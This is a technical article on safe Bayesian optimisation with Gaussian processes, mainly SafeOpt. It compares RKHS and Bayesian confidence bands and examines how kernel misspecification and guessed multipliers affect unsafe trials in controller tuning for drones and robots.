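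On a finite set of settings, a draw does have a finite norm, so one can compare the two bands directly. Of all the functions that pass through a draw's values at N settings, the one with the smallest norm has a squared norm that averages exactly N. *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) obtains the same N as the trace of a matrix and uses it to show that the draws leave the RKHS as N grows. To cover 99 per cent of draws, B would have to be about 33 on a grid of 1,000 gains and about 102 on a grid of 10,000. The RKHS multiplier can never be smaller than B, whereas the Bayesian multiplier rises only from 6.0 to 6.4 between the two grids.

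The gap is wide because the RKHS band must also hold for the worst function of norm 33, whose entire norm can go into an error at one setting. A typical draw spreads its norm over a thousand independent directions, so very little of it contributes to the error at any one setting.

### A continuous range of settings

The finite formula grows with |D|, so it gives nothing for a continuous range. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, closed this gap without an RKHS norm. They cover the range with M balls of radius τ, apply the Bayesian argument at the centres and then extend the band to the points in between. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every x in the range,

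|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ c σ(x) + (L_μ + L) τ + c ω(τ), with c = √( 2 ln(M/δ) ).

L_μ and L are Lipschitz constants of the prediction and of f, and ω(τ) bounds how much σ can change over a distance of τ. The engineer can make τ tiny because c depends on M only through a logarithm. In the paper's simulation, the range measured 10 by 8 and τ was 10⁻⁸, which gives a bound on M of about 10¹⁸ and a c of 9.6. The theorem covers one data set, so an algorithm that updates its band every round must also divide δ among the rounds.

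The formula needs the Lipschitz constant L, which Lederer and colleagues derive from the prior. The slope of a GP draw is also a GP, whose kernel comes from differentiating k, so the prior implies a distribution for the steepest slope. Their theorem uses this distribution to give an L that holds with a chosen probability. For their simulated system, this L was 10 to 100 times larger than necessary, which did no harm because the formula multiplies L by 10⁻⁸.

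SafeOpt, by contrast, multiplies L by the distance between settings. For a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1 and a range of gains one length scale long, the theorem gives L ≈ 38 with 99 per cent probability, although the slope at any one point has a standard deviation of 1. With that L, SafeOpt would certify only gains within 0.04 of a seed whose known score is 1.5. The derived constant works for the confidence band on a continuous domain, but it would stop exploration at once in SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule.

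Lederer and colleagues describe their assumptions as weaker than those of the RKHS theorems. They assume that f is a draw from the GP with the chosen kernel, that the noise is normal with known variance, and that the kernel is smooth enough to have Lipschitz draws. They objected that earlier bounds excluded normal noise, relied on an information gain that is hard to compute, and required the RKHS norm. The modern RKHS bound has removed the first two problems, so only the objection to the norm remains.

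They also argue that the GP covers many more functions than the RKHS. For the squared-exponential kernel, they write, the draws fill the space of continuous functions, whereas the RKHS contains only analytic functions, which are extremely smooth. But according to the monograph by Kanagawa and colleagues, the draws are infinitely differentiable with probability 1, so they do not fill the space of continuous functions, although they can come arbitrarily close to any function in it.

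The Bayesian guarantee does not carry over to functions in the RKHS, even though the prior's samples come from a larger space. By Driscoll's law, the whole RKHS has probability zero under the prior, so the Bayesian theorem would still be true if the confidence band failed for every function in the RKHS. Srinivas and colleagues proved theorems for both models and remarked that "Neither Theorem 2 nor 3 encompasses the other."

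In the simulation, the unknown function was a fixed formula, a sine plus a logistic curve, rather than a draw from a GP, and the team fitted the kernel's parameters to data. The band was rather conservative, as the paper acknowledges. The result is evidence that the method can work on a smooth function, but it does not test the 99 per cent figure.

### Which model suits one machine?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that the problem SafeOpt addresses is frequentist by nature, because the machine being tuned has one fixed f. If this f is unusual, a confidence band that holds for most other functions does not guarantee the safety of people near the machine.

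The argument for a prior is practical. Engineers can say that scores typically vary by about 1 and that gains 0.05 apart behave differently. They can set a kernel's height and length scale directly from these judgements, but not B. If they have already tuned many similar machines, the prior may describe a real population. Avoiding a prior is also difficult, because some methods for estimating B reintroduce one.

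A GP prior implies much more than the engineer meant to assume. With a squared-exponential kernel of height 1 and length scale 1, the slope at any given gain has a standard normal distribution, so the prior probability that its magnitude exceeds 5 is about one in 1.7 million. An engineer who picks that length scale because a cliff seems unlikely has not judged it to be that unlikely, and a cliff is what crashes a drone. A norm bound B is hard to choose, but it makes the worst case explicit. Under the same kernel, a bound of 10 allows slopes of up to 10 at any gain, and the guarantee holds equally for every function within the bound.

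*Uncertainty Bounds for Kernel-Based Regression* (Carè, Pillonetto and Campi, 2018) shows the effect of a wrong prior by estimating a 50-step random walk from 100 noisy readings, with a 95 per cent Bayesian region.

- With the correct prior, the region contained the true walk.
- When the prior's standard deviation for the steps was a third of the true one, the region was too narrow and missed the walk.
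- When one step in ten, on average, came from a normal distribution ten times wider, the region missed a sudden jump in the middle.

These are single examples and don't show how often such failures occur. In both failures, though, the noise in the readings was exactly what the model assumed, and only the prior for f was wrong.

### Positions between the two

The two models are closer than the zero-one law suggests, because GP draws can come arbitrarily close to RKHS functions, even though the draws are never RKHS functions themselves. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses this fact. It assumes a fixed function with norm at most B, but checks safety on finitely many GP draws. With enough draws, at least one is close to the true function everywhere, with high probability.

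The number of draws the theorem requires grows at least like exp(B²/2). For a system with one state variable and δ = 0.01, that factor alone requires about 34 draws when B = 2 and more than 10²² when B = 10. The required closeness multiplies both numbers further. The paper reports that far fewer draws are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

Carè and colleagues instead weaken the prior. They still use the kernel to describe how the values of f are related, but they no longer assume a normal distribution. They require only that the noise and the independent random steps that generate f be symmetric around zero. All three random walks above meet this condition.

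To test a candidate for f, the method computes the noise and random steps that the candidate implies. It combines them into a single score, then recomputes the score many times, randomly flipping the signs of the noise and steps. For the true f, these flips don't change the score's distribution, so the original score is equally likely to take any rank. Rejecting candidates whose score is among the top 5 of 100 therefore gives a region that contains f with a probability of exactly 95 per cent. This holds even if the engineer has misjudged the scale of the prior, but the 95 per cent refers to repeated experiments in which both f and the noise vary.

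Baggio, Carè and colleagues (2022) develop this into a general framework in *Bayesian frequentist bounds for machine learning and system identification*. They criticise both standard models because bounds for a fixed space of functions are often too conservative to be useful, while Bayesian regions need a complete prior, whose choice can strongly affect the probability that the regions contain f.

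In Baggio and colleagues' framework, the user decides how much prior knowledge shapes the region and, separately, how far the guarantee depends on that knowledge being true. For a model with a finite number of parameters, the guarantee can hold without assuming the prior is correct, so a bad prior makes the region less useful but not invalid. For a function that no finite set of parameters can describe, which is the usual case for a GP, they find that the user has to rely on the prior much more.

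Safe exploration poses a further obstacle because the 2018 proof treats the settings as independent of the noise. If the error in a reading had the opposite sign, SafeOpt might have chosen different flights afterwards, so flipping signs would no longer leave the statistics unchanged.

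## What happens when the kernel is wrong?

Both the frequentist and the Bayesian band depend on the kernel, which engineers usually pick from a short list of standard ones. In the frequentist band, a wrong kernel can invalidate the bound on the bias, because that bound uses the norm of f under the chosen kernel, even if another kernel describes f better. The bound on the noise still holds, because it does not involve f.

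The effect of a wrong kernel depends on the RKHS norm of f under that kernel. Suppose an engineer has a correct bound B for one kernel but runs the GP with another. The norm of f may be modestly larger under the second kernel, in which case a larger B restores the guarantee, or it may be infinite, in which case no B is large enough.

### The wrong length scale

*On the Inclusion Relation of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Zhang and Zhao, 2011) gives conditions under which the RKHS of one common kernel contains that of another. It compares the kernels' Fourier transforms, which show how much weight each kernel gives to each frequency. If the true kernel's weight is at most M times the assumed kernel's weight at every frequency, the assumed RKHS contains every function in the true one, and each function's norm there is at most √M times its norm in the true RKHS. If no such M exists, some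 functions in the true RKHS lie outside the assumed one.

For a squared-exponential kernel, the weight at frequency ω is proportional to exp(−ℓ²ω²/2). If the assumed length scale is too long, the assumed weights decay faster than the true ones, and the ratio of true to assumed weight grows without limit as frequency increases. If it is too short, the ratio is largest at frequency zero, where it equals (true length scale / assumed length scale)^d for d parameters. The function space for a longer length scale is therefore contained in the space for a shorter one. The norm of f can grow by up to the square root of the largest ratio, which is a factor of 5 for two gains and a length scale five times too short.

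The danger lies in assuming too long a length scale. Minh (2012) showed in *Further Properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that the RKHS contains a single squared-exponential bump if and only if the assumed length scale is less than √2 (about 1.41) times the bump's own. The table uses a one-parameter bump with height 1 and length scale 1, which has norm 1 under its own kernel. The last column gives σ at a distance of 1 from a single noise-free reading.

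| Assumed length scale | Norm of the bump | σ at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| 1.4 | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | infinite | 0.60 |
| 4 | infinite | 0.25 |

The RKHS norm is still below 2 at a length scale of 1.4 but is infinite at 1.5. The engineer can't detect this from σ, which shrinks as the length scale grows. At a length scale of 4, the band is less than a third as wide as it should be, and no finite value of B is correct.

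If the assumed length scale is too short, the RKHS norm can grow, so a proven band needs a larger norm bound: B multiplied by (true / assumed)^(d/2), or by a cautious estimate of that factor. Fiedler and colleagues concluded in 2021 that underestimating the length scale is harmless, but their proposition leaves B unchanged, and their argument requires that the norm not grow.

A wrong length scale does less harm with Matérn kernels. Zhang and Zhao show that exponential kernels, which are Matérn kernels with ν = 1/2, generate the same space of functions at every length scale. By the same comparison for other values of ν, assuming too long a length scale increases a function's norm by a factor of at most (assumed / true)^ν. With ν = 1.5 and a length scale four times too long, that limit is 8. A function with norm 10 under the true kernel could then have norm 80 under the assumed one, so an engineer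 who kept B = 10 would be using a bound eight times too small.

### The wrong family

A Matérn kernel's weights decay polynomially with frequency, much more slowly than the squared exponential's. Every function in a squared-exponential RKHS therefore also lies in every Matérn RKHS, but no Matérn RKHS is contained in a squared-exponential one, whatever the length scales. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* identifies the Matérn spaces with Sobolev spaces, which require only a limited number of derivatives. Functions in a squared-exponential RKHS are analytic, so their values on any short interval determine their values everywhere.

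This excludes some safety scores that an engineer might use. If she records −1 for every crash, or caps the score at 2 for every flight that is good enough, the score is constant over a range of gains. The only function in a squared-exponential RKHS that is constant on an interval is the zero function, so the theorem doesn't apply to her score for any B.

Choosing too rough a kernel family errs on the side of caution but slows exploration. In the earlier example with a known score of 1.5 and B = 2, the squared-exponential band certified gains within 0.67 length scales. Under an exponential kernel with the same length scale, Zhang and Zhao's bound allows the norm to be 1.58 times larger. With that kernel and B raised to match, the certified distance falls to 0.10 length scales.

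### Why a close approximation does not help

The squared-exponential kernel is universal, meaning that on a closed and bounded range, functions in its RKHS can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. The kernel family and length scale still matter because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper, the safety guarantee requires f itself to lie in the RKHS, which is a much stricter condition. Universality also puts no limit on the norm of the approximating function.

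To see how large that norm can be, suppose the assumed length scale is 1 and f is a bump of height 1 with a length scale of 0.25. Let g be any function in the RKHS that is within 0.01 of f between −1 and 1.

1. Take nine settings from −1 to 1, spaced 0.25 apart, and add up the values of g there with the weights 1, −8, 28, −56, 70, −56, 28, −8, 1.
2. For f, this sum is 9.47. The sizes of the weights add up to 256, so replacing f by g changes the sum by at most 2.56. The sum for g is at least 6.91.
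3. By the defining property of the RKHS, the sum equals the inner product of g with the same weighted combination of kernel bumps. Those bumps overlap so much that they nearly cancel, and the norm of the combination is only 0.0154.
4. The norm of g is therefore at least 6.91 / 0.0154, or about 450.

With B = 450, a known score of 1.5 certifies only gains within about 0.003 length scales of the seed. SafeOpt works on a finite grid, where every function has a finite norm, but this does not help because matching the nine values of f exactly already requires a norm above 600.

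### What happens in simulation

In 2021 Fiedler and colleagues also ran their coverage test with the length scale wrong in each direction, again on functions of norm 2. When the functions had a length scale of 0.5 and the GP assumed 0.2, the band contained all 50 functions every time, even though B was unscaled. When the functions had a length scale of 0.2 and the GP assumed 0.5, the band missed 2 of the 50 functions more often than δ allows at δ = 0.1, and 13 at δ = 0.0001.

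The multiplier also fell, from 4.20 to 3.88 at δ = 0.1. A longer length scale makes the readings look more redundant, so the log det shrinks along with σ, and both changes narrow the band.

The failures appeared only when the team built its test functions from an orthonormal basis of the RKHS. With the more common method, which sums kernel functions centered at different points, no test function broke the bound more often than δ allows, so a researcher using only that method would have accepted the wrong kernel.

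In 2024 the team ran SafeOpt itself, with a valid multiplier, δ = 0.01 and a Lipschitz constant set slightly too high. Each test used 100 functions of norm 10 on the interval from 0 to 1, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 trials per run. To test an overlong length scale, the team used Matérn kernels for both the functions and the GP, and set the GP's length scale to four times the true one.

SafeOpt then tried unsafe settings, but the paper gives contradictory figures for how often. It reports violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but also reports that the worst function had violations in 943 of its 10,000 runs, or 9.43 per cent. An average over functions can't exceed the figure for the worst one. The first preprint and the published journal version both contain the contradiction, so neither number should be quoted as the failure rate. If either is correct, violations occurred on at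 least one function more than nine times as often as δ allows.

The paper mentions no violations when the length scale was a fifth of the true one, but the algorithm found poorer settings. The team also generated functions from a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5 and gave the GP a squared-exponential kernel with the same length scale. Performance was almost the same as with the correct kernel family. The team suspects that the length scale matters more than the family.

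This comparison is weak evidence that swapping the kernel family is safe, because it measures how good the best setting was and the paper gives no count of violations for it. The test functions are sums of Matérn bumps, which lie outside the squared-exponential RKHS, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to those runs. SafeOpt also had a correct Lipschitz constant throughout, which limits how far an incorrect confidence band can extend the safe set.

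### Adding a margin for the misfit

One repair is to admit that f is only close to the RKHS. Suppose that f = g + m, where g has norm at most B and the misfit m never exceeds ε in size. The prediction is a weighted sum of readings, so the misfits at the tried settings add an error of at most ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|. The identity for σ² in the earlier proof limits this sum to √(t/λ) σ(x) after t trials. Adding the misfit at x itself gives

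|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (β + ε√(t/λ)) σ(x) + ε.

With t = 30, λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the multiplier rises by 2.7. At a setting used in nine of the 30 flights, the total margin for misfit is about 0.14.

Ilija Bogunovic and Andreas Krause used a widened band of this kind in 2021 to bound regret. Their algorithm has no safe set, so Fiedler and colleagues rightly object that it may try unsafe settings. But if SafeOpt used the same band, its safety argument would hold unchanged, provided that the engineer knew valid values of both ε and B.

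Those two values are hard to supply together. For the narrow bump above, ε = 0.01 requires a B of at least 450. With ε = 0.1, a similar calculation with five values gives a lower bound on B of only about 10, but the multiplier must then rise by a further 5.5 after 30 trials. A margin for misfit works for small distortions of a function that the kernel describes well, but it works poorly when the length scale is four times too long.

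*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) reduces the misfit term in the regret bound. In the 2021 bound, that term grows like √γ · nε over n trials, or √γ · ε per trial. The new algorithm divides the range into regions and fits a separate model in each, so that misfit in one region doesn't affect the others. The term then grows like nε, up to logarithmic factors, provided the kernel's eigenvalues shrink fast enough within each region.

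They also bound the prediction error for a fixed data set. In that bound, ε is multiplied by the Lebesgue constant, which measures how much the fitting procedure can magnify a small change in the function. For one parameter, this constant grows only logarithmically as the nominal noise shrinks, if the kernel's eigenfunctions behave like sines and cosines and its eigenvalues fall steadily. Periodic Matérn kernels meet these conditions, but an ordinary squared-exponential or Matérn kernel on an interval may not.

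The error bound could not certify a run of SafeOpt even with a suitable kernel. It applies to one setting chosen in advance and assumes that the tried settings are drawn independently from one distribution, but SafeOpt's are not.

The 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues has a repair aimed at safety, which measures the error in the kernel instead of the error in f. If the true and assumed kernels never differ by more than ε̃, and f has norm at most B under the true one, a wider band holds with probability 1 − δ for settings chosen in any order. After N readings the theorem makes three changes:

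- it raises the nominal noise variance in the multiplier from λ to λ + Nε̃
- it adds a term to σ²
- it adds a margin proportional to the size of the vector of readings

With a length scale of 0.5 in place of 0.2, the band contained the true function in every test, but its average width was about 95. A function of norm 2 always stays between −2 and 2, so the band carried no information. It was so wide partly because the two kernels differ by up to 0.59, which adds about 30 to the nominal noise variance after 50 readings, and partly because the margin, as its formula is printed, does not fall to zero when the kernels are identical. Much of the width therefore comes from the proof technique. A sharper theorem might give a narrower band, but the engineer would still have to know how far her kernel is from the true one.

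### Using the prior only to place bets

The standard theorem uses the kernel both to limit how rough f can be and to determine how the imaginary gambler divides the stake. Only the first use requires the kernel to be right. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (Neiswanger and Ramdas, 2020) separates the two.

One method starts from a GP prior that may be wrong. For each candidate function, it divides the average likelihood of the readings under functions drawn from the prior by their likelihood under the candidate. For the true f, this ratio starts at 1 and never grows on average, even if the prior is wrong. By Ville's inequality, it therefore stays below 1/δ in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. The confidence set after each round contains the candidates whose ratio is still below 1/δ, and it stays valid however the algorithm chooses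 its settings.

In the simulation, f came from one GP prior and the method used another. The ordinary Bayesian band was already narrow and wrong after three readings, and it was still wrong after 60. The new band was very wide at first and narrowed with more readings. When the prior is correct, the ordinary band is narrower than the new one.

This is a coverage guarantee, so SafeOpt could use it for safety. It still requires normal noise with a known variance and a class of candidate functions that contains f. Neiswanger and Ramdas suggest defining the class by a bound on the RKHS norm or on the Lipschitz constant. A bad prior then only widens the band, but a norm bound that is too small can still make the band miss f.

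### Fitting the kernel during the run

Most users of GPs choose the length scale by maximum likelihood, taking the value that makes the readings so far most probable, and refit after each trial. Refitting voids the frequentist guarantee because the kernel then depends on the noise in the readings, whereas the proof assumes a kernel fixed in advance. The fitted kernel can also be badly wrong.

Suppose a drone has flown at two different gains and scored 1.5 both times, with λ = 0.01. Under the squared-exponential kernel of height 1, the likelihood of the two readings keeps rising with the length scale, so maximizing it gives an infinite length scale. The prediction is then 1.49 at every gain, with a standard deviation of 0.07. With B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the multiplier on the standard deviation is about 5.1, so the lower end of the band is 1.13 everywhere. If the algorithm judges each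 gain by the band at that gain, it certifies the entire range, including any gains that crash the drone.

The same thing happens with any two scores near 1.5 that differ by less than 0.14, however far apart the gains are. Such close scores are likely in safe exploration, because it begins with small steps around a seed where f may be nearly flat. A Lipschitz constant fixed beforehand would limit the damage, but one derived from the fitted kernel as B/ℓ would be zero.

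Toni Karvonen and Chris Oates showed in 2023 that maximum likelihood estimation for GPs is ill-posed when the readings are noise-free. A tiny change in the data can produce a disproportionate change in the fitted model's predictions, so an engineer cannot count on the fitted band being approximately right even if the readings are nearly exact.

Other methods adapt the length scale in a more controlled way. In 2019 Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause published an algorithm that gradually shortens the length scale on a schedule. Because the spaces are nested, the RKHS grows until it contains f, and the algorithm then finds the optimum without knowing the right length scale. This guarantee covers regret but not safety. Until the length scale is short enough, the confidence band may not contain f, and the algorithm may choose some poor trials. A regret-minimising algorithm can make up for these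 later, but in safe exploration one of them may cause a crash.

Alexandre Capone, Armin Lederer and Sandra Hirche addressed safety directly in 2022. They use the data to compute a region of kernel parameters that contains the true ones with a chosen probability, and widen the band to cover every kernel in the region. After a few flat readings the region still includes short length scales, so the band stays wide where the maximum likelihood fit would have narrowed it sharply. The probability is Bayesian and relies on a prior over the kernel parameters and on f being a draw from a GP whose kernel belongs to the assumed family. If the true kernel is outside that family, the region cannot contain it.

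## What happens when the multiplier or the norm bound is guessed?

Even with the right kernel, SafeOpt needs a multiplier β, and the theorem's formula for β requires the norm bound B. Fiedler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, every SafeOpt implementation before theirs had replaced this formula with a rule of thumb, usually a constant β of 2.

### The constants in use

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of SafeOpt to tune a controller, on a real quadrotor, with β set to 2. Fiedler and colleagues list others who fixed β. Turchetta and colleagues (2016) also chose 2, Helwa and colleagues (2019) and Baumann and colleagues (2021) chose 3, and Sukhija and colleagues (2022) chose 4. The original SafeOpt paper does not report its exact settings, but Fiedler and colleagues infer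 from its descriptions that it also used a rule of thumb.

The habit has lasted. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, most practical applications still fix β at a value such as 2 or 3. Recent experiments handle the choice in several ways:

- *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which adjusts the tilt and beam width of antennas, uses β = 2. The stated reason is that larger values explore too much and smaller ones get stuck in local optima.
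- Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, give the theoretical formula, including B, but report values of 2.5373 and 2.797 in their simulations.
- Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, reduce β by one per cent whenever their robot finds nowhere certified to go, down to a minimum of 1.45.
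- *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adjusts β during the run according to how many violations have already occurred, which suits only users who can accept some.
- *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) keeps a proven band, but its algorithm cannot start until the user supplies the RKHS norm of every safety function.

Engineers have reason to avoid the formula, since they do not know B and the formula's values are often too cautious to be useful. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (2024) fixes β at 3 in every round and calls this "fairly common" because theoretical values are very cautious. That was certainly true of the 2010 bound, whose multiplier could exceed 1,000. The modern formula gives about 10 for a function of norm 10, and even that can prevent a run from starting.

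In SafeOpt, β scales the width of the band, which determines both which settings count as safe and which of those the algorithm tries next. The reason given for the value of β in the antenna experiment concerns only the second role, and a value that makes the search efficient does not necessarily make it safe.

### What a constant multiplier means

The theorem's multiplier is B plus a noise term, so a constant of 2 can match it only if the norm of f is below 2, and usually not even then. If the engineer enters the true noise variance in the GP formulas, so that λ = R², then with λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1 the noise term alone is 3.04 after a single trial. No value of B can then justify a constant of 2 or 3, even if f is zero everywhere. The band may still hold, because the theorem has slack.

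A constant multiplier β has a clearer meaning if f is a draw from the GP. The score at the next setting is then normally distributed around μ, however the algorithm chose that setting, as in the proof of the Bayesian band. If the algorithm certifies each setting by that setting's own current band, the chance that a certified score is below h is at most the chance that a normal variable falls more than β standard deviations below its mean.

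| β | Largest chance that one certified trial is unsafe | Largest chance of any unsafe trial in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 7.4% | no useful limit |
| 2 | 2.3% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.1% |

These multipliers are smaller than the Bayesian value of about 6 for 1,000 settings because only the settings the algorithm tries count here. The argument doesn't cover the original SafeOpt, which keeps old certificates even if later readings have lowered the band.

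An engineer who trusts the prior can therefore justify β = 4 for a short run, and perhaps β = 3, but β = 2 is much harder to justify. The chance of an unsafe trial is close to the limit in the table only when the lower end of the band is close to the threshold, but SafeOpt tries many such settings because it expands the safe set from its edge. These limits hold only if the prior is right, and they guarantee nothing for one fixed function.

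### How often does the band fail?

Fiedler and colleagues tested the multiplier β = 2 on fixed functions. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 from a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a GP with the correct kernel, and checked on a fine grid whether the band contained the whole function. On average, the band missed part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

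That standard deviation measures how much the 100 functions differ and is not a margin of error. If every function had the same 27 per cent chance of a miss, the standard deviation would be only about 45. The actual value is almost 90 times larger and close to 4,450, the largest possible for counts with this average. So the band must have failed nearly every time for some functions and hardly ever for others. For example, 33 functions that failed in 83 per cent of data sets and 67 that never failed would give almost the same average and standard deviation. The average of 27 per cent is therefore a poor guide to any one machine, because a machine has only one f.

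The design of the test may explain part of this split. According to Fiedler and colleagues, the readings all came from settings between 0 and 1, but the check covered settings from −2 to 2. Far from the readings, the prediction is about 0 and σ is about 1, so the band runs from −2 to 2. A function of norm 10 can reach 10, and any function that exceeds 2 there leaves the band in every data set, whatever the noise. These misses would not endanger a run of SafeOpt, because the lower end of the band is too low there for the algorithm to certify any setting as safe.

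### Unsafe trials and runs that never start

A band failure causes an unsafe trial only if the function lies below the band at a setting that SafeOpt uses to certify others, and by more than the margin that the Lipschitz rule leaves. To measure this risk directly, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt in the set-up of their length-scale tests, with a million runs of 20 trials each, spread over 100 functions. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average. This time the kernel was correct, so only the multiplier could be wrong.

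The first column of the table shows runs with a constant β of 2. In the other columns, the algorithm calculated β from the theorem with δ = 0.01 and the stated value of B. The true norm was 10.

| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (true) | B = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that never started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Runs with an unsafe trial, average over functions | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0% | 0% |
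| Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

Final performance compares the setting the algorithm rated best with the best setting overall. A score of 0 means the algorithm's setting performs exactly at the safety threshold, and 100 means it reaches the true maximum.

With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the worst of the 100 functions had 1,338 unsafe runs out of 10,000. With β = 2, the same function had 2,862. The averages over the 100 functions are far lower, and with B = 2.5 the average is below the 1 per cent that δ allows, so a guarantee on the average would have held. But SafeOpt's guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and with B = 2.5 the worst function's unsafe rate was 13 times the allowed rate.

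The B = 2.5 column also gives an idea of how a constant β of 3 would perform. In their main comparison, Fiedler and colleagues used noise within ±0.01 and λ = 0.01, which makes β roughly 3 throughout the run when B = 2.5. This is an approximation, because they describe the noise differently for the single function. On these functions, B = 2.5 reached the same final performance as β = 2, and unsafe runs were less than a quarter as common.

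With the true norm, none of a million runs was unsafe, although δ would have allowed 10,000. But 30 per cent of runs never started, meaning they could only repeat the trial at the seed. After 20 trials at one setting, with λ = 0.01, σ has fallen to 0.022. The lower end of the band is then about 0.045 below the prediction for β = 2, 0.23 for B = 10 and 0.46 for B = 20. A run never starts if its seed's score exceeds the threshold by less than this, and the Lipschitz rule requires a little more margin to reach even the next grid point. In these tests, some seeds could be as little as 0.02 above the threshold.

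Doubling B raised the share of runs that never started from 30 to 68 per cent. A factor of two is a small error, because engineers cannot derive B from anything they know about the machine. If an engineer guessed B = 100 for these functions, the seed would need to score more than 2.2 above the threshold after 20 trials.

Final performance fell only from 88.75 to 76.69 per cent, even though most runs at B = 20 made no progress, mainly because of how the team chose the seeds. Each seed was a random point on the stretch of safe settings around the function's highest peak, so a run that never moved could still end with a good score. Engineers usually run SafeOpt because their starting controller is poor, as the drone's first pair of gains was, so a run that makes no progress is a larger loss for them than these figures suggest.

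### The case for a constant

Engineers who use a constant β can point to their results on hardware. Besides quadrotors, the survey of controller tuning lists safe Bayesian optimisation on rotational drives, legged robots and a Furuta pendulum, which balances a rod on a rotating arm. It mentions only one team that reported safety violations, Wischnewski and colleagues in 2019, who blamed badly chosen GP parameters rather than their β of 2.

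The drone's 30 flights without an unsafe one are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Even if the flights had been independent, the record would be compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a nearly 10 per cent chance of each flight being unsafe. Teams are also more likely to write up a run that worked than one that destroyed the equipment.

Exploration can stay within safety limits even when the GP's uncertainty intervals are badly wrong. Tonini and colleagues simulated 12 rounds of exploration on a system with two state variables, and no trajectory broke a limit. But in the first three rounds, the GP's nominal 95 per cent intervals contained only 37 per cent of the test points. They warn that a GP that underestimates uncertainty can produce safe sets that are too large, and they recommend calibrating it before relying on a certificate.

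The kernel, rather than β, may also explain part of the hardware record. According to the survey, the most common choice is a Matérn kernel with short length scales, which keeps σ large between trials. In the earlier example with a known score of 1.5, a multiplier of 2 certified gains within 0.67 length scales of the seed, while a multiplier of 4 would certify them only within 0.36. An engineer who uses β = 2 with half the length scale she believes in is therefore about as cautious, on the first step, as one who uses β = 4 with the full length scale. The first engineer's success would be poor evidence that β = 2 is safe for someone with a well-fitted kernel.

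On some tasks β hardly matters. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) tested values of 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a simulated musculoskeletal model. Performance was similar throughout, and safety, if anything, became slightly worse as β increased. A larger multiplier therefore does not automatically make an algorithm safer when it also influences where the algorithm searches.

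The strongest argument for a constant multiplier is that the theorem requires more caution than many tasks need. The million runs without a violation at B = 10 support this, since a smaller multiplier would have kept the failure rate below 1 per cent on those functions and allowed more runs to start. Many tasks can also tolerate some failures. Fiedler and colleagues give the example of a robot whose crash wastes an experiment but causes no damage. A few crashes may then be worth accepting, because bolder exploration can find better settings. They point out, however, that other algorithms suit such a task better than SafeOpt because they deal with crashes explicitly, and some allow a fixed number of failures.

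Shinde and colleagues simulated a ground robot that had to reach a goal without entering hazards such as craters or quicksand, using 425 runs for each method. With β fixed, the robot reached the goal in 70.35 per cent of runs, broke the safety limit in 6.82 per cent, and did neither in the remaining 23 per cent. When they allowed bolder exploration by cutting β each time the robot got stuck, successes rose to 88.47 per cent and violations to 9.88 per cent, and fewer than 2 per cent of runs ended with neither.

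So the rule gained about six successes for each additional violation, which is a good trade if a violation is less bad than losing six missions. It is a strange trade for this task, because the threshold in the simulation represents irrecoverable events, such as tipping over or setting off a landmine. About one in seven of the runs that would have got stuck without the rule ended in such an event. Shinde and colleagues suggest that the robot could show its user the lower β before it moves, so that a person decides whether to accept it.

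### Why nobody can tune the multiplier on the machine

Fiedler and colleagues reply that SafeOpt is meant to meet a hard safety requirement, under which no trial should be unsafe except with a small, stated probability. The requirement applies from the first trial, so an engineer has no earlier phase in which to find a good β.

They consider two ways of choosing a constant. The engineer may find it by trial and error, but then the trials, and any crashes they cause, are part of the method. Or she may take it from earlier projects, in which case she is using a cautious optimiser without a guarantee. They therefore regard SafeOpt with a constant and SafeOpt with the theorem's multiplier as solving different problems, and declined to compare their performance.

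Trial and error would also take thousands of trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a constant keeps the failure rate below 1 per cent on one machine, an engineer would need about 300 independent runs without a failure. If each run starts again from the seed and takes 20 trials, that is 6,000 trials for a method meant to need only 20 or 30. She could use a simulator instead, but then the guarantee would depend on how well the simulator matches the machine.

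Experience is also a poor guide because a run visibly gets stuck right away when the multiplier is too large but often looks normal when it is too small. An engineer who adjusts β after each disappointing run will therefore tend to lower it, and Shinde and colleagues' rule does the same automatically.

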